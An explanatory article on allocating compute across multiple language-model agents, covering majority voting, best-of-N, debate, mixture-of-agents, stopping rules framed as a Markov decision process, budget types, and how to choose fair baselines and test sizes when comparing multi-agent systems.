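# Running several AI agents on a fixed compute budget: which agents to run, what they share, when to stop and how to combine their answers

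## Agents, rounds, votes and budgets

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. A multi-agent system has several language models, or several copies of the same one, work on one question and combines what they write into one answer. Builders use these systems because a model that gets a hard question wrong will often get it right on another try, or after reading a different attempt. Each try and each message between models uses computing power, usually called "compute". Builders seldom have as much compute as a question could use, so they need to get the best answer they can from a fixed amount.

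Models read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. One request to a model is a call. Its input tokens are the question, the instructions and any documents or earlier answers that the system passes along. Its output tokens include any reasoning the model writes before its answer. Providers charge for input and output tokens separately because they take different amounts of work. A model can process a whole prompt in one pass, but it needs another pass for each token it writes. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes generation time mainly to arithmetic and to moving the model's weights from memory to the processor.

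Input tokens can account for most of a call's cost, even though each one costs less than an output token. *Mid-Harness* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, uses reference prices for the small model Qwen3.5-9B of $0.08 per million input tokens and $0.13 per million output tokens. At those rates, a call that reads 6,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs $0.00061, nearly four-fifths of it for input. Input cost therefore matters once agents start reading one another's work.

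An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and possibly tools such as web search, run for one or more calls. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* uses the word more narrowly, for models "autonomously using tools in a loop", which may make dozens of calls before answering. A round is one step in which a set of agents runs. The system may then decide what to do next. Agents in the same round can run in parallel, but a new round has to wait for the previous one to finish.

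K agents working for T rounds make roughly K × T calls if the first set of answers counts as round one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) starts from this rule of thumb. For example, three agents that answer and then revise once make six calls. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) instead numbers the first answers as round zero, so two rounds of debate in that paper mean three calls per agent.

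A budget is the most that a system may use, measured in tokens, dollars, calls or time. The unit affects how large a run looks, since ten calls made in parallel take about as long as one call but cost ten times as much.

### Ways to spend more compute on one question

The simplest way to use a compute budget is to let one model reason for longer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers, and many current models do this without being asked. Each step can build on the one before, but an early mistake can carry through the later steps.

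A majority vote over independent samples guards against that. The system puts the same question to a model several times, with some randomness in how it writes, and returns the most frequent final answer. The method is also called self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. When asked for the distance between the stops, the model left out the last 15 miles in its single most likely attempt (its "greedy" answer) and gave 40. Two sampled attempts set out the sum differently and both reached the correct answer, 25. Voting helps because correct attempts tend to agree, while mistaken ones tend to give different answers. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as a number or a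 multiple-choice letter.

Best-of-N also makes N separate attempts, but a verifier then picks one. The verifier may be a test suite, a proof checker or another model that scores each attempt. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to estimate whether a solution was correct, drew 100 solutions to each problem and returned the top-scoring one. With their smaller model, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then fell, which they attributed to the growing chance of a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Checking also uses compute. *LatentSift* (2026) deals with software tasks that have 16 candidate solutions each. On one set of candidates, an average verifier call uses 22,900 tokens, so scoring all 16 would take about 366,000. *LatentSift* instead filters the candidates by running them first, then calls the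 verifier on only about four.

In debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which each agent answers alone, then receives the other agents' answers in its next prompt and is asked for an updated response. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent counts 225 gems and another 595. After reading both answers, the first agent corrects its number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. A round later it reaches the correct total, 595. With three agents and two rounds, debate was 85.0% accurate on grade-school mathematics, against 77.0% for a single agent and 81.0% for a majority vote. The margins of error for debate and the majority vote overlap, and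 how much debate adds to a vote is still in dispute.

Mixture-of-agents also has models read each other's answers, but it arranges them in layers and has one model, the aggregator, write the final answer. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), agents in the first layer answer separately, and those in the next read all of these answers and write new ones. Because the aggregator writes new text instead of counting votes, the method suits letters and essays, where no two answers will match. The standard system has six models and three layers, which takes thirteen calls if only one model runs in the last layer. It won 65.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges responses to 805 instructions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o won 57.5%. That is a good result for open models, but their system used thirteen calls per answer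 and GPT-4o used one.

A lead agent divides the question among its workers, while the other methods give every agent the same question. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent plans the research and creates subagents, which search independently and report back. The lead agent then decides whether to look further. This system found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a task at which a single agent failed using slow, sequential searches. Anthropic reports that, compared with a chat, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many.

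Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates these methods by whether any call reads text from a separate line of work. In debate, mixture-of-agents and lead-agent systems, some calls do, which adds input tokens, but no call does in a longer chain or a majority vote.

### Why extra compute helps less each time

If a question has two possible answers and each call independently picks the right one 70% of the time, the majority of three calls is right 78.4% of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). The same calculation for other odd numbers of calls gives the following.

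| Independent answers | Majority is right | Gain per added answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | |
| 3 | 78.4% | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 83.7% | 2.6 points |
| 11 | 92.2% | 1.4 points |

The gains from adding answers shrink because two more answers can change the result only when one side leads by a single answer, which happens less often as the number of answers grows. The eleventh answer still uses as much compute as the second.

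Voting can also lower accuracy. If each answer to a two-way question is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of eleven about 25%. Voting can tolerate less accurate answers when a question has many possible answers, because the correct one only has to be the most common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right just 30% of the time but whose wrong answers vary widely, so a vote still recovers the correct answer.

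Best-of-N with a perfect verifier does even better, because only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five succeeds 83.2% of the time and at least one of ten 97.2%. Here too, the first five attempts raise the success rate far more than the next five.

Experiments show the same flattening. In the self-consistency paper, a vote over 40 chains of reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% with one chain to 74.4%. The paper still recommends starting with 5 or 10 chains, since accuracy usually levels off quickly. Wunderlich and colleagues tested the open model Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, using up to about twenty times the compute of a single chain. One chain scored 64.3%, the best majority vote 68.7%, the best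 debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%, about seven points above the single chain. Voting stopped improving at around ten samples. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so the gain over a single chain is more certain than the order of the other three methods.

Real agents also fall short of the table's figures because they share errors. Models that learned from similar text tend to give the same wrong answer, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This tendency to be right or wrong on the same questions is usually called error correlation, written ρ.

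### Four decisions

Running several agents on a budget means deciding which agents to run next, what each may read, when to stop, and how to combine the answers. The first three decisions can come up again after every round. A builder can make all four in advance ("five samples, then a vote") or leave them to a controller, which is a rule or trained model that chooses the next step based on the answers so far.

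The question of when to stop predates language models. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) developed tests in which the experimenter decides after each observation whether to take another. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for a choice between two simple hypotheses, such a test needs the fewest observations on average of all equally reliable tests. Self-consistency brought repeated sampling and voting to language models in 2022, and multi-agent debate followed in 2023.

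OpenAI faced all four decisions in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the problem and reached a proof some 88 hours after the first one started. OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for the run, or one message for roughly every 48,000 tokens.

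OpenAI first spread its agents across all the open Millennium Prize problems and some others. It moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a group of nearly 100 settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in some 50 hours. More than half of the effort's 300 billion output tokens still went to other problems. Agents could message only their own group until the researchers used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to gather each group's most useful insights and put them into new prompts. The agents didn't need to vote at the end, since one correct proof is enough. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, spent another 17 hours rewriting the argument so that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, could verify it.

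## Writing the task as a sequence of decisions

Whether another call is worth making depends on what the system would do with its answer, so a designer has to make the four decisions together. The standard tool for choices like these is a Markov decision process, which describes a task as a series of situations, or states. In each state the system takes an action, which has a cost and leads, partly by chance, to a new state. "Markov" means that the state holds everything about the past that matters for the next choice.

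### States, actions, costs and rewards

For several agents working on one question, the state has four parts: the question, the answers so far, a record of which agents have read which answers, and the budget left. *Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration via System One-Guided Computational Division of Labor* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a state much like this. Its reading record is a graph in which each finished call is a point, and an arrow runs from one call to another if the later agent received the earlier one's full response.

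The arrows matter because agreement is weaker evidence when agents have read each other's work. Three agents that work separately and all answer "B" provide three pieces of evidence, but if two of them read the first agent's answer and went along with it, there may be little more than one.

The system can either stop and return an answer or run another agent. Running an agent means choosing a model, a role and the earlier answers to put in its prompt, and in a parallel system one action may start several agents at once. The choice of earlier answers alone creates many possible actions. A fifth agent can receive any combination of the four earlier answers, which gives 16 possible prompts. Over five calls in a row, there are 1,024 ways to choose which earlier answers each agent sees (1 × 2 × 4 × 8 × 16).

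The cost of an action is the price of the tokens its calls use, including any earlier answers in their prompts. The reward comes at the end and is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, though for an essay it might be a quality score.

This setup has one controller that makes decisions using the whole state. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) instead models a team in which each agent acts on its own partial view of the task.

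### The Bellman equation

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy earns the highest expected reward after costs, and an equation that Richard Bellman published in the 1950s describes it. Write R(s) for the expected reward from stopping in state s, and c(s, a) for the expected cost of taking action a there. Write V(s) for the value of the state, which is the most that the system can expect to earn from s onward, minus the costs still to come. Then

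V(s) = max { R(s), maxₐ ( E[V(s′)] − c(s, a) ) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a, and E is the average over the states that might follow. In words, the value of a state is the larger of two amounts. One is what the system would earn by stopping now. The other is what it would earn by making the best available call, paying for it, and then acting as well as possible from wherever that leads. Past spending doesn't appear in the equation, because no later choice can change it.

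The equation defines the value of each state in terms of the values of later states. If the number of calls is limited, a designer can start from the last possible call and work backwards, a method known as dynamic programming.

### A case small enough to solve

In the earlier two-way question, each independent call is right 70% of the time. Suppose the two answers are equally likely at the start. A right answer adds 1 to the score, each call subtracts 0.02, and the system may make at most three calls.

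The calculation starts with the third call. If the first two answers disagree, the odds are even again. Stopping would earn 0.50, while a third call would earn 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the system should make the call. If the first two agree, their answer is right 84.5% of the time (0.49 ÷ 0.58). A third answer couldn't change the majority, so the system should stop.

One step earlier, after a single call, stopping earns 0.70. A second call agrees with the first 58% of the time and disagrees 42%. Making the second call is therefore worth 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.68 − 0.02, or about 0.756, so the system should make it. The same calculation at the start gives the value of the whole plan, 0.736.

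| Answers so far | Leading answer is right | Value of stopping | Value of calling again | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 0.500 | 0.736 | Call |
| One | 70% | 0.700 | 0.756 | Call |
| Two that disagree | 50% | 0.500 | 0.680 | Call |
| Two that agree | 84.5% | 0.845 | 0.825 | Stop |

The best plan is therefore to make two calls and add a third only if the answers disagree. This takes 2.42 calls on average and gives the right answer 78.4% of the time, the same as always making three calls. Its average score after the penalty for calls is 0.736, compared with 0.724 for always making three calls and 0.68 for making one.

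A controller that looked only one step ahead would miss this plan and stop after one call, when the answer is 70% likely to be right. A second call leads either to an agreement, which is 84.5% likely to be right, or to a tie, which leaves a 50% chance. The probability-weighted average is still 70%, so the second call by itself adds no accuracy and costs 0.02. It is worth making only because it makes a third call possible.

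*Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which is about tuning experiments, not language models, splits the value of continuing into two terms that fit this case well. The net gain is the value of one more step by itself, here −0.02. The option value is what the step adds by making later steps possible, here 0.42 × 0.18 = 0.0756. Their sum, 0.0556, is the difference in value between continuing and stopping after the first call.

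A one-step rule, which computes further only if computing once and then stopping beats stopping now, can stop too early but not too late. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved this in *Selecting Computations* for programs that choose which simulations to run before they act, such as a Go program picking a move. Whenever the one-step rule would compute further, the best policy would too, because computing once and then stopping is one of the plans available to the best policy. The best policy may also continue when the one-step rule would stop, because a program often needs more than one result before it switches to a different action. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give the same reason why greedy selection, which always takes the most useful single observation next, loses its usual guarantee of coming close to the best result.

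Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of knowing the truth outright divided by the cost of one computation. In the small case, knowing the truth would raise accuracy from 0.5 to 1, so the best plan would average at most 25 calls even without the three-call limit.

### Three ways to write the budget

The small case put a price on each call and limited the number of calls. Builders use three kinds of budget, and each can lead to a different plan.

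When each question has a hard budget cap, the state has to include the remaining budget, because a call that makes sense with plenty left may be impossible later. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, pair the task's state with the remaining budget and subtract what the agent used after each turn. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks separate budgets for tool calls and output tokens. In Lamb and colleagues' tests, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts, even though it was told its total and remaining budget at every turn. A builder who needs a hard cap has to enforce it from outside or train the agent to stay within it.

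A cap on the average limits compute use across many questions, so one question may go over if others stay under. This flexibility can help a lot. In the small case, a hard cap of two calls makes the second call useless, because the system cannot make a third. If the cap is an average of two, the system can follow the full plan on about 70% of questions and answer the rest after one call.

| Budget | Best plan | Average calls | Accuracy |
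| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard cap of two calls | One call on every question | 1 | 70.0% |
| Average cap of two calls | Full plan on 70% of questions, one call on the rest | 2 | 75.9% |
| Price of 0.02 per call | Full plan on every question | 2.42 | 78.4% |

The last two rows keep the limit of three calls on any one question.

An average can hide many failures, however. In *INFRAMIND*, Kabir, Zheng and Lou (2026) trained a system of agents to keep its average response time within a time budget, then checked each request against a deadline. In one test, mathematics questions arrived at 50 a minute, each with a deadline of 300 seconds. The average response took 255 seconds and 75.6% of answers were right, but only 42.6% were both right and on time. Lamb and colleagues warn of a similar problem in training, where an agent can exceed tight budgets and make up for it by staying well under generous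 ones if a single constraint pools them.

A penalty on each unit of compute can replace a fixed limit. The system subtracts the penalty from its reward and keeps making calls as long as they are worth it, so the state doesn't need to include the remaining budget. In the small case, the full plan is best when the penalty is below about 0.059 per call, one call is best between 0.059 and 0.20, and guessing is best above 0.20.

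The best plan under an average cap is also the best plan at some price, called a Lagrange multiplier. For an average cap of two calls, that price is 0.059, where the full plan and the single call have the same net reward and the system can use any mix of the two. Builders rarely know the right price in advance, so Kabir and colleagues adjust it during training, raising it when the agents exceed their budget and lowering it when they use less than their budget.

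*SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) combines the approaches. It chooses a model for each turn of a conversation, either a small one or a large one that costs ten times as much per token. The formulation starts from a cap on average cost, then adds the remaining budget to the state, so that a session ends when its budget runs out. A router trained to imitate past choices spent too much on early turns and ran out in more than 31.8% of sessions, compared with under 1% for SeqRoute. An operator can also set a price on tokens at run time, and raising it shifts the router toward the cheaper model without retraining.

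A hard cap on compute suits a deadline or a fixed quote to a customer. Someone controlling a monthly bill can limit average compute instead, and putting a price on compute makes sense when the builder can say what a right answer is worth.

### Why real systems are harder

The small case depends on facts that a real system doesn't have. Most importantly, a real system can't see whether an answer is right, so it has to estimate that probability from agreement, a verifier's score or the model's own confidence. In the small case, the system could calculate that two matching answers were 84.5% likely to be right only because it knew the accuracy of each call. The theory can handle this uncertainty by including in the state a probability for each hidden possibility, called a belief, but the resulting decisions are only as good as the belief. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses this approach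 for an agent that must decide whether to keep working or pass its task up to another agent.

A rough estimate of accuracy is often enough to choose the best plan. In the small case, the same plan is best for any accuracy between about 57% and 97%. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) proves a similar result for decisions about how to end a task, where an error in an estimated probability does no harm unless it moves the estimate past the point where the best action changes.

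Correlated errors do more damage. Suppose that on 80% of questions every later call repeats the first answer, and on the rest the calls are independent as before. Each call is still right 70% of the time. The full plan now adds only 1.7 points of accuracy over a single call, instead of 8.4. This gain of 0.017 is less than the average cost of the extra calls, 0.022, so a single call is now the best plan. A designer who measured only the accuracy of each call would see no difference between the two situations.

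Costs are uncertain too, because nobody knows how many tokens a model will write until it has finished. *MeterRouter* (2026), a system that trains a controller to choose agents under a budget, calculates each call's cost afterwards from the provider's token counts. Under a price or an average cap, a system can plan with the expected cost. Under a hard cap, it has to reserve enough for the longest answer the model might write. Zhou and colleagues limit each answer to 2,048 tokens, so the worst case is at least known.

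The biggest obstacle is that the state consists of text. The small case has four states in which the system must choose, but two agents almost never write the same answer word for word, so the same state may never occur twice in a real system. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the state is the agent's entire history, which grows with every step, so no table can hold a value for every state. The possible actions are also unlimited, because the agent can write anything into a tool call.

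Exact solutions can be impractical to compute even when the problem involves no text. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a question with two possible answers that a system can put to several models with different prices and accuracies. Even assuming independent answers and known accuracies, they find cases where the best policy needs every available model. They consider that policy intractable to compute in practice and develop a simpler rule that uses two models.

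### Shrinking the state

Papers deal with this by keeping only part of the state. An early example for language models is DER, from *Efficient Dynamic Ensembling for Multiple LLM Experts* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its state contains only the question and the latest answer. Each action picks one of eleven open models, which reads that answer and tries to improve on it. The prompt presents the earlier answer as a student's work and asks for a more satisfactory one. A route can have up to four steps, so there are 16,104 possible routes.

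At each step, DER rewards the controller for the quality of the new answer, measured by its similarity to a reference answer, with a bonus for improving on the previous answer. It subtracts a small penalty for the model's computation. It also adds a fixed amount if an answer passes a quality threshold within four steps and subtracts the same amount if none does. The textbook reward, by contrast, comes only once, at the end.

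There is no reference answer when a real user asks a question, so Hu and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether an answer is good enough to stop. On their main test set, 38.1% of routes ended after one model and 38.2% used all four steps. Without the classifier, extra calls raised the average total size of the models run from 17 billion to 28 billion parameters and lowered the quality score from 75.0 to 73.3. The gain from routing varied by task. On grade-school mathematics, DER got 35.0% of questions right, while its best single model got 33.7% with half as many parameters.

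Keeping only the latest answer loses information that a good plan may need. In the small case, a controller with that state couldn't tell whether the first two answers agreed, so it couldn't follow the best plan and would do no better than stopping after one call. DER avoids some of this loss because each model reads the previous answer, so a disagreement may show up in the new text.

Zhou and colleagues' system, S1-MAS, keeps much more in its state, including every finished response, a list of the checks agents have already made, and the number of tokens left for passing responses between agents. Each question gets 2,048 of these tokens, and sending the same response twice counts twice. An agent that solves the question without reading earlier work uses none of them, so a separate limit of four worker calls controls the rest of the compute use.

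S1-MAS simplifies the actions instead. Before each step, a program lists the tasks that fit the remaining budget, such as solving the question afresh, reviewing the current answer or comparing two differing answers. Laya, a small model that scores options without writing text, then picks a task or finishes. On six benchmarks with GPT-4o, S1-MAS averaged 94.0% accuracy with about 850 GPT-4o tokens per question. DyLAN, the next most accurate system, scored 93.1% with about 10,200. The token counts leave out Laya and another small model that finds relevant passages, but the time measurements include both.

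Laya's choices helped, since picking at random from the same lists lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 82.3% in a separate test with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. But S1-MAS never solves a Bellman equation. Laya scores the options without estimating each one's net reward, and it was not trained on these tasks. S1-MAS takes its state and list of actions from the formal problem but relies on a general-purpose model's judgment to choose among them.

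Vatsa and Eiers solve the equation for a single agent that helps phone customers. Simple rules reduce each conversation to four facts: the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything blocking a fix, and which checks remain. Dynamic programming or a simpler ordering rule can then find a good move for each combination in advance. The language model Qwen3.8-27B solved 29% of tasks alone and 96% when it followed this plan, with 93% fewer model calls. They also show that the plan loses at most 2ε per decision on average if any two conversations with the same four facts differ by at most ε in the cost of finishing after each possible move.

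The method works when the same decisions keep coming back. It helped little on SymPy issues, where the agent has to repair a mathematics library and most of the work is writing the code. The same limit applies to teams of agents on open-ended work. Some problems allow a very small state. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) studies a model that repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, and its state is only the score of the best version so far. This works because each version can be run and scored automatically.

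## Counting the cost and fixing the comparison to beat

Before building any of these systems, a designer should decide how to count what the system uses and which simpler system it has to beat. A designer who waits until the results are in will be tempted to choose whatever favors the new system. The three-agent debate worked out below uses as many tokens as about 19 independent samples but costs only as many dollars as about 11, and a vote over 11 samples is easier to beat than a vote over 19.

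### Six resources

PACE, the framework that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes (the name stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), records six resources for each system.

| Resource | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning tokens | Tokens that models write while thinking, before the visible answer |
| Total tokens | Input and output of every call, including role instructions and repeated messages |
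| Money | The price of all calls |
| Latency | Waiting time, either with all calls in a row or along the slowest chain of parallel calls |
| Independent samples | Answers that agents wrote without reading another agent's work |
| Tool and verifier calls | Uses of search engines, compilers, test suites and other outside programs |

The six resources can't sensibly be added into one total, because seconds, dollars and tokens have no fixed exchange rate. The value of a second, for example, depends on who is waiting. A sum would also count some usage twice, since reasoning tokens are part of total tokens and both count toward the price. PACE therefore compares one resource at a time. Before seeing any results, the designer declares which resources the two systems must match on, and then reports all six. A resource that nobody measured should be recorded as missing, not as zero.

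The total should include calls to the aggregator, the controller and any judge, which are easy to miss. If a vote and a debate both use the same first answers, those answers count toward the total for each. Providers' token counts can leave out prompt text stored from an earlier call, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends counting with a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Reasoning tokens are the hardest to count. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, judged the provider's reported numbers unreliable and tried other ways of counting. When they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's requested thinking budget from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, one of these counts rose only from 535 to 1,267. They ended up comparing systems at the same requested budget. Other researchers can reproduce that comparison, but the requested budget may be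 far from the number of tokens the models use.

### What a debate costs in samples

The obvious opponent for a debate is a vote over as many independent samples as the same tokens would pay for. Suppose the prompt has c tokens and each answer has ℓ tokens, so that one sample uses c + ℓ. A debate of K agents over T rounds makes KT calls, and each call uses at least that much. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others wrote in the previous round, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens in all. Dividing the total by the size of one sample gives the number of samples that cost the same:

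k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ ÷ (c + ℓ)

Here r is the fraction of one sample's tokens that are output. With a 200-token prompt and 800-token answers, one sample uses 1,000 tokens and r is 0.8. A debate with three agents and three rounds then uses as many tokens as 9 + 12 × 0.8 = 18.6 samples, whereas counting only calls would give 9.

The answer changes if the designer counts money. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, a sample costs as much as 200 + 5 × 800 = 4,200 input tokens. The debate uses 11,400 input tokens and 7,200 output tokens, so it costs 11,400 + 5 × 7,200 = 47,400, or about 11.3 samples. It looks cheaper because most of what it adds is input. At the Qwen3.5-9B prices quoted earlier, where output costs only 1.6 times as much as input, the same debate costs 15.4 samples.

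Any vote finishes sooner than the debate, because a vote's calls can all run in parallel while the debate must run three rounds in sequence. A baseline that takes as long as the debate would be a single agent that reasons for three times as long as an agent does in one round.

These differences can change which method wins. In the earlier two-way question, a vote over three samples is right 78.4% of the time, a vote over 11 is right 92.2% of the time, and a vote over 19 is right 96.7% of the time. A debate that reached 85% would beat the three-sample vote, which uses the same number of agents, but lose to the other two. Real samples share errors, so real votes improve more slowly as samples are added, and the vote has to be run to measure how much more slowly.

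Costs climb faster if agents read the whole history. When every agent receives all the answers from every earlier round, including its own, the formula becomes KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r, which grows with the square of the number of rounds. For the same three agents:

| Rounds | Cost in samples, reading the previous round | Cost in samples, reading every earlier round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
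| 3 | 18.6 | 30.6 |
| 5 | 34.2 | 87.0 |
| 10 | 73.2 | 354.0 |

Both formulas assume that all answers have the same length, so they are useful for planning but don't replace a measurement. For five agents and three rounds, the first formula gives 15 to 55 samples, depending on r. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debate of that size used 19,571 tokens per question, the equivalent of 22.4 samples.

### Drawing the frontier

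Comparing a debate with a vote of the same cost tests the debate at only that cost. The accuracy–cost frontier covers the whole range of costs, and a designer can estimate it for voted samples from a single batch of calls.

1. Draw a pool of independent samples for every question, say 16, and record their tokens.
2. For each number k from 1 to 16, calculate how often a vote over k of the samples is right.
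3. Plot that accuracy against k times the average tokens per sample.
4. Fit a curve that never falls as cost rises, because a system with a larger budget can always leave some of it unused.

Straight lines join neighboring points on the curve. A system can reach the values in between under an average cap by taking, for example, seven samples on some questions and eight on the rest. The designer then subtracts the curve's accuracy at the debate's average cost from the debate's accuracy. PACE calls the difference the frontier gap.

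The pool must have enough samples to match the debate's compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi planned a pool of 16 samples but then needed to compare it with a debate that used as much compute as 22.4 samples, and so had to extrapolate the curve until a later batch of calls extended the pool to 24.

The fitted curve can also be too low. In one test, most samples shared the same mistake, and accuracy fell from 14.1% with one sample to 7.8% with a vote over five. The fitted curve settled at 10.9%, below the accuracy of a single sample. To support a claimed gain, PACE therefore uses the highest accuracy reached with the same compute or less as the baseline. In this test that was 14.8%, which halved the debate's apparent lead.

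Even a good voting curve is only a lower limit on what agents can do without reading each other's work, because a few longer chains of reasoning might beat many short ones. If a debate falls below the curve, its messages clearly weren't worth the compute they used. A debate slightly above the curve has beaten voting, but perhaps not the best single-agent method.

Essays and other free-form answers need a different baseline because no two of them match. PACE offers two: a fixed program that returns the sample most similar to the others, and a single extra model call that reads all the samples and writes an answer. The extra call is the smallest possible form of communication.

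### Which baselines can show a gain

PACE sorts baselines into four categories according to what they hold equal:

- Category A is a single answer from one model.
- Category B is a vote, or another fixed rule, over several independent samples, with no resource held equal.
- Category C holds a named resource equal or under a shared limit, as Tran and Kiela did with thinking tokens.
- Category D is a frontier across a range of costs.

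The category letters aren't a ranking, because a Category B vote with a generous budget can be harder to beat than a Category C baseline that matches on something unimportant.

Under PACE's directional rule, a debate's gain counts only if the baseline used at least as much of every declared resource. If the baseline used no more than the debate and did at least as well, there is no gain, because the baseline could have been run within the debate's budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with an invented debate that uses 3,600 tokens per question and is right 70% of the time.

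| Baseline | Tokens | Accuracy | Debate's lead | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer (A) | 500 | 60% | +10 points | Undecided, since the debate used 7.2 times as many tokens |
| Vote over three samples (B) | 1,500 | 68% | +2 points | Undecided, since the baseline used less |
| Frontier at the same cost (D) | 3,600 | 72% | −2 points | No gain from debate |

A paper that reported only the first row could claim a ten-point improvement. Undecided cases are common in practice, making up 109 of the 516 multi-agent configurations in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies.

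The useful baseline that needs the least compute is a vote over the answers the agents give before reading each other's. Every debate starts with these answers, so the vote takes no extra calls. Choi, Zhu and Li compare debate with this kind of vote, using the same five answers that start the debate. The vote always uses less compute than the debate, so it can rule out a gain from debating but can't establish one. If the debate wins, the designer has to compare it with a vote over a larger pool of separate answers.

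The comparison by Wunderlich and colleagues described earlier falls into Category D. Debate and mixture-of-agents had small leads over a majority vote, but PACE counts those leads as undecided because the systems' costs were not equal on each question.

The debate and the vote also need the same tools. If the debate can run a test suite, the vote should be able to filter its samples with it. Otherwise, the comparison measures the effect of the test suite. If the debate mixes several models, the comparison should include a vote over the same models and the strongest single model, each with the same compute budget.

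### How many questions the test needs

Both systems should answer the same questions, and the analysis should compare their scores on each one. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation in their scores is shared, and taking the difference on each question removes it. When answers are simply right or wrong, only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better.

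That makes the required sample size easy to estimate. Let D be the share of questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, and let d be the difference in accuracy that the designer wants to detect. Then the number of questions is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the systems are equally good, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If the systems disagree on 10% of questions and the true difference is 2 points, the test needs 7.84 × 0.10 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,960 questions. Only the roughly 196 questions on which the systems disagree affect the result, and the better system would win those by about 118 to 78. A 5-point difference would need only about 314 questions. If the two systems answered separate sets of questions with accuracies of 70% and 72%, each would need about 8,000.

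Many tests are much smaller. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured how much two equivalent systems' scores can differ by chance. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, with and without a way for agents to pass on warnings. The two setups should have performed alike on the first attempt at each task, because there were no warnings yet. One led by 10 points in one run of 100 tasks, and they tied in another. A different pair showed an 18-point gap that passed a significance test, then a 3-point gap in the other direction in a repeat run. The provider's system offers no way to fix the randomness, and the conversations diverged once the simulated customer wrote its first message.

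In the run with the 10-point lead, the equivalent setups disagreed on 32 of the 100 tasks. By the formula above, a 100-task test with that much disagreement can reliably detect only differences of about 16 points, and finding a 5-point gain would take about 1,000 tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy looked at ten recent multi-agent designs, and the reported gains for seven of them were smaller than the noise the two researchers had measured. Those designs were tested with other models and tasks, so their gains may still be real.

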